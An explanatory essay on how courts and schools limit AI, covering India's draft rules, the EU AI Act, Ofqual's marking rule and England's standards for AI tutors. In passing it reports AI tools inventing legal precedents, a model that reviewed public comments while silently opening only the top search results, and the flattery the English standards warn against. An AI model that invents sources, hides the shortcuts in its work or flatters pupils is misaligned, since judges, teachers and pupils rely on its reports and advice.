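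The courts describe the guidelines as recommendations and provide neither a penalty for ignoring them nor a way to find out who does. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, welcomes the limits but objects that judges don't have to disclose their use of AI, which leaves lawyers to hunt for false citations. Lee also sees the guidelines as a professional restraint applied to a workload problem, which governments created by appointing too few judges and clerks.

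One question on the checklist could help: did the judge work out her own analysis before consulting the tool, and did she keep a record of it? With such a record, she could later show that the reasoning was hers. But the checklist is voluntary, and a judge who wants to save time is probably the least likely to fill it in.

Limits that apply only to judges can also miss the court staff who use the tools. Law clerks and interns do much of the research and drafting in many courts, and staff had used the AI in both American cases. Only three of the courts that answered Canadian Lawyer's survey, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, said they had rules for how law clerks may use AI.

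### Bans on decisions by machine

India has proposed stricter limits than Quebec. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would apply to each court and tribunal in the country once its chief justice brought them into force. They are still a draft, which the court published in June and opened to comments until mid-July. The association of lawyers who file cases at the Supreme Court urged caution about using AI in the courts, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

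Under the draft, no judge may reach an outcome through "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". Courts may not use risk scores for any purpose, including bail, or use AI to predict how a defendant or witness will behave. They also may not use a system that nobody can explain if it could materially affect someone's rights or liberty. No authority can relax these prohibitions.

The ban on AI decisions is weaker than the ban on AI forecasts. Any AI output on a sentencing question counts as advice, which a judge must evaluate independently. An Indian court could therefore apparently get permission for a model that suggests a sentence, but never for a nine-factor score like the PSA. The evidence that programs can beat judges is strongest for forecasts, such as who will miss court, so concern for accuracy doesn't explain why the ban on scores is stricter. That ban makes more sense as a way to stop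 courts from jailing people for what similar people have done.

The word "alone" makes the first ban hard to enforce. A judge who reads a model's draft for two minutes and signs it can say she made the decision. A party harmed by a prohibited use may apply to the court where it happened, but must first learn of it. Officials would also have to report violations to a new AI secretariat. The draft requires reasonable care in checking AI output, but lets the responsible officer skip the check if he records his reasons.

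Critics of strict rules can point to India's backlog, which the blog post *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) puts at over 56 million cases. Alongside its prohibitions, the draft tells courts to look for ways AI can reduce delay, and creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. Permitted uses include transcription, translation, scheduling and legal research. These may shorten some delays, but they don't add judges to decide the cases. Hasty use also has risks. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* reports that an Indian trial court has already relied on precedents that AI made up.

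In an opinion of December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court said that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes, and that its output may serve only as a reference. Judges and other users may stop using it at any time. Yet the opinion also encourages courts to have AI flag rulings that deviate from those in similar cases. If a judge's superiors can see these alerts, she may find it safer to follow the pattern, even though she is formally free to depart from it. Whether Chinese judges decide for themselves in practice depends partly on what happens to those whose rulings are often flagged.

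In Resolution 615 of March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, banned AI systems that don't allow human review. It also banned systems that predict crime or reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour as a basis for judicial decisions. But the resolution lets judges use language models to help write rulings, as long as they review the text and take full responsibility for it. Quebec's guidelines advise judges against using language models this way.

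### Europe's oversight duties

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A separate directive has a similar rule for criminal cases.

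The word "solely" raises the same problem as "alone" in India, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "solely". Its 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, a judge who routinely signs a program's drafts might not count as a human decision-maker. But data protection authorities have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant would have to raise the point before a judge.

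The EU AI Act regulates AI systems before any judge uses them. It allows the use of systems it classes as high-risk only under duties such as documentation, testing and human oversight. These systems include AI intended to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but not software that only anonymises judgments or handles office work. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

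If a company sells a court in Lyon a program that proposes damages in injury cases, the company must document how the program works and when it fails, and build it so that a judge can reject its proposals. The court must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the program. The program must log its operation automatically, and the court must keep the logs for at least six months.

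These duties don't yet apply. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless their makers change the design significantly before that. Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based only on profiling or personality traits. The ban probably doesn't cover a score based on a defendant's criminal record, because it uses facts about past offences.

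National regulators can ask for the documentation and logs, but they may not interfere with a court's judicial work. They could more easily discover that the program in Lyon has no override button than that it has one the judges never press. Critics such as Ben Green would say that the Act relies on the doubtful assumption that people can oversee these systems well.

Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on its intended use. A court that adopted a general chatbot for legal analysis might have to take on the maker's duties. But a judge who used one privately at home would leave no official record for the regulator to inspect.

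### Guidance and disclosure

England and Wales rely on guidance rather than prohibitions. The guidance allows judges to use AI for tasks such as summarising long documents, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis and tells them not to put confidential information into public chatbots. It addresses careless mistakes more than deliberate delegation. In December 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued guidelines for courts worldwide that also recommend human oversight, transparency and auditing, but it can't enforce them. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that the state's chief justice wants AI to be "an aid to, not a replacement of" judges' decisions. Guidance like this can be revised quickly when the technology changes, but a litigant usually can't rely on it to overturn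 a ruling.

Officials disagree most clearly about disclosure. In England and Wales, judges generally don't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, including any use of AI. New Zealand tells its judges that they needn't disclose using a chatbot. The Council of Europe, which has 46 member countries and is separate from the EU, takes the opposite view in guidelines from December 2025. Webber Wentzel quotes them as giving parties "the right to know" which elements of a ruling AI assisted with. According to an extract from the Council of Europe, they also guarantee access to a human judge and make AI output non-binding. But these are guidelines, and Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to tell the parties they used AI.

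This may change. According to media reports that Webber Wentzel cites, a draft policy in South Africa would require judges to name any AI tool they used and say what it contributed to a court document. India's draft would require courts to declare their own use of AI on a standard form.

The best argument for disclosure is that litigants otherwise have no way to prove that a judge used AI. Even in *FJL v TGO*, where every error was confirmed, Opperman couldn't conclude that the acting judge had used it. South African judges keep their deliberations confidential, and courts presume that they have honoured their oath unless strong evidence shows otherwise. If judges had to declare what AI they used, an appeal court would have something specific to test.

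Opponents can reply that judges don't disclose what their clerks wrote either. Milo recalls drafting an arbitrator's award as a trainee in 1999. The losing company found out and challenged the award, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it. Milo says the parties had agreed to the assistance, and the court asked whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. Canadian law is similar, according to Lee. A Canadian trial judge copied large parts of one side's written arguments into his reasons, and the Supreme Court held that copying does not by itself make a judgment invalid. The party challenging the judgment must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge hadn't considered the issues independently.

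The comparison between chatbots and clerks is only partly convincing. A court employs its clerk, while a chatbot may belong to a company with cases before the same court. A clerk can also explain how she found a case and knows when she is unsure, whereas a chatbot may present an invented case in the same confident tone as a real one.

Requiring judges to disclose AI use could also discourage honesty. A judge who admits that AI drafted two paragraphs gives the losing side a new ground of appeal, while a colleague who says nothing avoids that risk. Few Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI, perhaps partly for this reason. Resolution 615 lets judges decide whether to mention AI in the ruling, but requires the court's own system to record automatically that AI helped to write it. This record allows monitoring and audits without inviting an appeal in every case, though it covers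 only tools that the court's system can detect.

Logs are more useful if they record how the AI reached its answer. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to review about 88,800 public comments on a change to American environmental rules and judge how well the government had answered them. It produced a structured memorandum with citations in 18 minutes. The log showed that the model had opened only the top ten results of each search, so it could have missed an important objection that ranked lower. A judge who saw only the memorandum would have had no reason to suspect this. Ho and Martin also want courts to record which version of a model they used, because an update may change the model's answer to the same question.

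### Approved tools

Bans and strict limits may lead judges to use AI tools that nobody supervises. Jaitley and colleagues surveyed US federal judges and found that 20.4% prohibited AI in their chambers, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. Ho and Martin point out that a ban may not stop a curious judge or clerk from using a model on a personal device. Even a Google search now often begins with an AI summary.

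By 2024, several judges of Quebec's Superior Court were already using AI on their own, with no oversight from the court. The court therefore gave 22 volunteers nine approved tools for 98 days in the winter of 2025–26, including a writing assistant, a translator and search tools for particular legal codes. Each tool had a narrow purpose and couldn't browse the web or open case files. The judges met every week to share what they had learned, and were instructed never to enter confidential information.

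The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports 893 sessions, 479 of them with the writing assistant. In tests with 90 invented questions, the tools generally scored well, but the citation checker produced a hallucination. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep using the tools. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence because the judges had volunteered and people often don't notice what influences them. Halfway through the pilot, a Microsoft update changed how the tools behaved, and the team had to retest them all. A court that checks a tool only when approving it may end up using something different from what it approved.

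The pilot ended in March 2026. The courts said in their guidelines that autumn that judges still had no authorised, secure tool of this kind. A Quebec judge who wants help with a translation therefore has to use a commercial product, turn off the setting that lets the company train on her text, and avoid entering anything sensitive. If she can't tell whether the setting works, the courts advise her not to use the product. Some judges will follow this advice and work more slowly, while others may go back to using AI privately, as they did before the pilot.

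Ho and Martin propose giving American judges a secure "playground" in which they could compare several leading models. The judiciary would negotiate contracts that forbid AI companies from keeping judges' questions or training on them. Otherwise, a technology company with a case before a judge might learn what she was thinking from her chat history. Stanford University runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time and contract help, and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model costs, so the federal courts could probably afford one. South Korea's Supreme Court chose a more expensive approach, spending over $7 million to develop its own sentencing model.

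A secure tool can still give wrong answers. Ho and Martin found that the AI in the legal research service Westlaw did worse than a general model on several research tasks. When they asked it in August 2026 to compare several states' laws on open public meetings, it analysed a municipal pension law for Pennsylvania instead and gave no answer for Tennessee. Judges also need to learn how such tools fail, yet 45.5% of those in Jaitley and colleagues' survey said their courts had offered no training. Three quarters of the judges who were offered training attended.

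### Who checks the system

By comparing thousands of rulings, an auditor can find errors that no single litigant would notice, such as a drafting tool that slightly favours landlords. India's draft would require an audit of every AI system used in courts at least once a year, a public register of approved systems, subject to confidentiality, and a database of failures that other courts can learn from. But courts would conduct the audits themselves and could not share source code or data with a third party for an audit outside the court. The EU AI Act also lets the makers of most AI systems for courts assess their own compliance without an outside examiner.

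An auditor who works for the court may not want to embarrass the judges who chose the system, and a company that tests its own system has an interest in a good result. Courts do have good reasons to protect confidential files, and a company may fear that an outside auditor will leak its code. But one of Loomis's complaints was that the formula was secret.

An outside auditor wouldn't need the code or real case files for the most useful tests. She could use Volokh's test for bias on a thousand fictional disputes, changing only a detail such as the tenant's first language. The court could run the tests on its own computers and publish the results. The tests would reveal many faults in the program, but not whether judges had followed its advice without thinking. To check that, auditors would also need to compare the system's drafts with the rulings judges signed, which few judges are likely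 to welcome.

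## Rules and limits for AI in schools

A seventeen-year-old hands in her history A-level coursework, a long essay worth up to 20% of the qualification. Her teacher runs it through marking software, which suggests 24 marks out of 40. He skims the essay, agrees and enters 24. She thinks it deserves 30, so she appeals.

Someone who loses in court usually gets written reasons and can use them to appeal to a higher court. This pupil, whose work was marked by software, gets a mark and a few unpublished comments, and the first person to review the mark will probably be another teacher at her school. If the software had moved her to a lower set instead of marking her work, she might have had no formal appeal.

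Pupils talk to AI tutors directly, whereas defendants don't use the risk scores that judges see. Many of those pupils are young children, and companies can sell the tutors straight to their parents. Some of the rules for schools therefore cover how a product interacts with a child, as well as what a teacher may delegate.

### Who may teach

California has three laws that require human teachers in its public colleges, all written by the legislator Sabrina Cervantes. The first, AB 2370, which covers community colleges, became law in July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2370* (2024). It requires a course's "instructor of record" to be "a person who meets the minimum qualifications to serve as a faculty member", as Inside Higher Ed reported when the legislature passed it unanimously. A second law for community colleges followed in 2025. The third, SB 928, requires California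 State University instructors to be human beings, according to *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, from the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes.

An earlier version of AB 2370, available on CalMatters' website, would have allowed AI only as a "peripheral tool" to support teachers in work such as assessment and tutoring. Legislators dropped this limit, and according to Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI*, the bill they passed doesn't mention AI grading or tutoring. If the history student were at a Californian community college, her instructor could let software mark every essay without breaking this law. A college could apparently also put one qualified person in charge of a large course taught mostly by software.

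These laws don't apply to schools for children, but a state can control AI-led schools by deciding which ones get public money. Arizona granted a charter to Unbound Academy, the online school that uses Alpha School's software, while Pennsylvania's education department turned down an application from the same group in January 2025. Alpha employs "guides", adults who motivate pupils but don't teach in the usual way. If a rule like California's applied to them, they would meet it if it required only a responsible human, but guides without a teaching qualification would not if it required one.

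### Who may mark

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. The reasons given in its policy paper (Ofqual, 2024) are that its rules require "a human based judgement" in marking decisions and that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain. The position hasn't changed since. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reports that a July 2026 update left the approach "the same".

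Ofqual's definition of an assessor covers only people, whether they mark work or check someone else's marks. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, from the exam board Gateway Qualifications, explains that the board's rule also covers work that schools mark themselves. Under such a rule, the history teacher can't simply pass on the software's mark of 24, and the colleague who hears the pupil's appeal can't leave the decision to software either.

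But the teacher did look at the essay, so the software wasn't the sole marker. The word "sole" leaves the same gap as "alone" in India's draft rules for courts. How much this matters depends on whether teachers correct a machine's wrong marks. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

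When 5 was too generous, the teachers corrected the AI's mark and a colleague's equally well. When it was too harsh, they corrected the AI's less, and the remaining error was 22% larger. For example, if they were still one mark too low after seeing a colleague's 5, they would have been about 1.2 marks too low after seeing the AI's. This differs from the research on judges, who tend to ignore risk scores. The mistakes most likely to go uncorrected are therefore those that hurt the pupil. Appeals can catch some of them, since pupils have a reason to challenge a mark that is too low, but only if they suspect that something is wrong.

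Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, discusses ways to keep human oversight meaningful. A person could mark every answer a second time, mark a sample, or monitor the statistics for a whole exam. Williamson warns that a reviewer may become anchored to the AI's mark, and suggests that marking in parallel avoids this. The history teacher would write down his own mark before seeing the AI's 24. If he had written 29, the pupil would have strong evidence for her appeal.

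Parallel marking removes most of the time savings, though. According to the working paper, there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response. A school that buys the software to save time therefore has to accept either a much smaller saving or less checking. Marking a random sample in parallel is a reasonable compromise, because it would at least show whether the software was usually too harsh.

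Running the essay through the software again wouldn't be a proper review. Williamson notes that a language model may not give the same response the same mark every time. The pupil could gain or lose three marks on appeal without anyone reconsidering her argument about the causes of the English Civil War.

The e-Assessment Association, which represents the digital assessment industry, thinks regulators should pay more attention to human error. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that examiners get tired and drift from the agreed standard, which is why exam boards already check their work. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The AI sent responses to a person when its confidence was low.

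The project isn't strong evidence for relaxing the rule, although the comparison with tired examiners is fair. With 50,000 responses, 91% agreement would leave about 4,500 disagreements. Sending doubtful cases to a person works only if the system's confidence reflects its accuracy, and Williamson warns that this isn't necessarily true of current models. An exam board could test this by having people also mark a random sample of the responses that the system marked with high confidence.

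A ban on AI markers may also miss other kinds of automation. Ofqual counts software as AI only if it can adapt and make decisions without a person, and it doesn't count a marking program that follows a fixed scheme written by experts. The formula used for A-level grades in 2020 was also fixed and written by experts, so it probably wouldn't have counted as AI either, even though pupils lost university places because of it.

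### A university student's appeal

In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator handles students' complaints against universities, but by law it can't consider matters of academic judgement. If a lecturer marks an essay at 58%, the student can't ask the adjudicator to decide that it deserved 65%. She can still argue that the university didn't follow its own procedure.

Wonkhe argues that AI marking could weaken this protection, because academic judgement requires an expert to have formed a view. The adjudicator can examine, as a question of fact, whether the lecturer formed one or just approved the AI's mark. The South African judge in *FJL v TGO* asked much the same question about a court ruling when she considered who the "true decision maker" was.

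In a case summary published in July 2025, an MBA student made a similar claim, that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to give the marker's own account more weight than an AI detector's result. That seems right, given how often some detectors are wrong, but it also leaves students with little hope of proving that AI was involved if the marker denies it. A university that officially adds AI to its marking process creates the evidence that this student lacked, so it has a good reason to make sure that its lecturers really mark.

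### What the EU treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act lists four uses in education as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the wording, which covers AI intended to:

- decide who gets into a school, college or course, or assign people to one
- evaluate "learning outcomes", including when the results "steer the learning process"
- assess what level of education someone will receive or be able to access
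- monitor students for "prohibited behaviour" during tests.

If the history pupil went to school in Lisbon, the EU AI Act would class the software that proposed her mark as high-risk, because the mark counts towards a qualification. The Act's duties on testing, documentation and human oversight would apply to the software from December 2027. The Act also requires schools to tell pupils when such a system helps to make decisions about them, and entitles people to an explanation of its role in any decision that significantly affects them. The explanation may help her most in an appeal, since in England she might never learn that software had proposed her mark of 24.

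The software would still be high-risk if her teacher signed off on its decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, draft guidelines from the European Commission say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. This avoids the problem with the word "sole". Software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as filing university applications, can be exempt, but never if it profiles people. Alpha School's software records how long each pupil pauses and whether they seem to be guessing, its chief learning scientist told Krudy and Miller. A European school that used such a record to place pupils in different programmes would almost certainly be profiling them.

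The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would exclude much everyday marking from the high-risk category. AI would be high-risk when used for summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, but not for formative assessment, which gives pupils feedback while they are still learning. The same software could therefore be high-risk when it marks coursework that counts towards a grade but not when it comments on a practice essay.

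That makes sense for a practice essay, because a bad comment does little harm and the teacher can correct it the next day. It makes less sense for adaptive software that keeps a ten-year-old on easy fractions for a year. None of the exercises is graded, but by the end she may be well behind her class. The Act's phrase "steer the learning process" seems to describe this well, so the draft may be narrower than the law it interprets.

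The EU's high-risk category for exam monitoring also has a gap. It covers software that watches students during a test, but may not cover software that checks whether AI wrote a student's homework, even though a student who is falsely accused could lose a place on a course. In England, Ofqual considers the use of AI as the only remote invigilator "unlikely to be compliant" with its rules.

### Reading pupils' emotions

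Since February 2025 the EU has also banned AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school can't use an AI camera to measure which pupils are bored, or to mark someone down for looking uninterested. It presumably also can't use one to infer that a student is cheating on a test because they seem nervous, since catching cheats is neither a medical nor a safety purpose.

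Allison Littlejohn argues that AI can't tell when a pupil who lacks confidence is ready for a harder problem. Software with a camera might one day learn to do this, but the ban stops EU schools from using it. Some pupils may lose useful help as a result. The ban still seems justified for now, because a child can't easily leave a classroom where software is analysing her face, and a faulty program could misread shy pupils in thousands of schools.

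The safety exception could become a loophole if companies say that detecting anger prevents fights. Under the Commission's draft, a system exempt from the ban can still count as high-risk, which limits the damage slightly. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that detects despair in a pupil's typed messages is therefore probably still legal, and in England the government wants AI tutors to do this.

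### How a product should treat a child

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, last updated in January 2026, set out what the government in England expects of companies that supply AI to schools. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, said the update was meant "to get ahead of emerging harms", according to Chantler-Hicks in Schools Week.

On homework, the department expects products not to give "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples by default". An AI tutor should start with a hint, ask what the pupil has tried, and show the whole solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It should also report to teachers how often pupils try to get it to do their work. The Turkish trial, in which an unrestricted chatbot harmed exam scores, supports this approach.

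A genuine attempt is harder to define. Many pupils in Tennessee answered Khanmigo with "idk", and pupils who learn that two wrong guesses unlock the solution will soon guess just to see it. The rule may also be too strict for beginners, who often learn well by studying a worked example before trying a problem. The department allows exceptions, such as for going over earlier material, but pupils may need an example more when they first meet quadratic equations than when they revise them.

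The standards on emotional development go further than any rule for courts. A product should avoid phrases such as "I think", and names or avatars that suggest it is a person, except in a short exercise such as a role-play in French. It should not encourage pupils to talk about private matters, try to build a personal relationship with them, or flatter them. The department's example of flattery is "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" A human tutor may keep a student working by remembering the novel the student is writing, but a product should not remember such a detail unless it is directly relevant to learning or the school needs it for monitoring.

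If a boy starts using his AI tutor at two in the morning and writes that "no one will help", the product should detect the signs of distress, direct him to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils. However, the boy may have told the chatbot because he thought no adult would find out. The department tries to balance these concerns by having teachers receive reports that show how personally pupils engage with the product, but not what they wrote. If pupils learn that serious messages trigger an alert, some will get help sooner, but others will stop writing them or move to an ordinary chatbot that won't alert the school.

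Most of this wouldn't help the history pupil, because the standards on giving away answers and on emotional dependence don't apply to software that only marks work. A marking product still has to work consistently, and its maker should have a formal complaints procedure, but that procedure covers safety problems, not complaints about a mark of 24.

### Guidance on teachers' judgement

International bodies and unions mostly give advice. In its 2023 guidance on generative AI, UNESCO recommended a minimum age of 13 for using such tools in class. In a report from the same year, the US Department of Education compared good educational AI to an electric bicycle, which makes the rider's work easier but leaves the rider in control. In July 2025, the department wrote to schools that they could spend federal money on AI, including tutoring, as long as it supports teachers instead of replacing them.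 The National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union, wants educators to help choose the tools.

Some official advice is less cautious. According to Education International, the UN's scientific panel on AI lists personalised education among the technology's main benefits, and the only education example in the panel's November 2026 brief on building capacity for AI is an AI tutor.

None of this guidance gives a teacher an enforceable right to override the software. If the head of the history pupil's school told staff to save time by accepting every proposed mark within three points of their own, a teacher could quote the guidance but probably couldn't rely on it in a dispute. A clause in the union's contract would protect him better. For example, it could allow teachers to refuse to sign marks they disagree with and require the school to give them time to read the work.

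### Jobs, shortages and enforcement

Critics can argue that laws requiring human teachers protect jobs more than students. Supporters of California's laws openly say they want to protect jobs. Two union organisations sponsored SB 928, and the president of one praised it for protecting "good union faculty jobs". An analysis for the California State Assembly quotes AB 2370's author saying that the bill "seeks to protect all faculty jobs" in the community colleges. Such laws can still be good for students, and the unions also say that students learn best from people who know them. But the ban doesn't depend on evidence, so even if an AI course taught statistics better than the average instructor, a Californian community college couldn't offer it without a qualified person in charge.

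The law may harm students most where teachers are scarce. A rural college that can't find anyone to teach statistics has to cancel the course, even if its students would gladly take an AI version. A better rule might let a college apply for an exception after showing that it had advertised the job at a normal salary, and require it to publish the students' results. Pupils can also lose access to help under the English standards, which say there should be a hard time limit that locks pupils out until a teacher or administrator resets it. A pupil who reaches the limit on a Sunday evening, with a chemistry exam the next morning and nobody at home who understands the subject, would have to revise without the AI tutor.

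There is very little evidence on whether anyone follows these rules. Ofqual can enforce its rules on exam boards, and its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told a House of Commons committee in January 2026 that it had taken 26 enforcement actions in the previous year. That total covers all of Ofqual's rules, so it doesn't show how well exam boards follow the one on AI. Ofqual also can't see whether teachers paste essays into a chatbot at home.

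The Department for Education's standards are expectations and carry no penalty of their own, though some overlap with binding laws on data protection and online safety. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) welcomed the January update but suspected that many of the tools schools were using or considering didn't yet meet it. This is one expert's impression, which the government could test quite cheaply by having testers pose as pupils and ask twenty popular products for the answers to a maths worksheet, then publishing the results.

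In the EU, nobody can measure compliance with the duties for high-risk AI systems until those duties apply. Companies also still lack most of the technical standards meant to help them comply. The standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026.

Much of the AI that children use falls outside these rules, however well they are enforced in schools. The high-risk rules for education apply only to AI intended for use in or in connection with educational institutions, and the English standards are mainly for companies that supply those institutions. If the history pupil's parents buy her an AI tutor that writes her essays and tells her they are brilliant, her school may not find out until she sits an exam without it.
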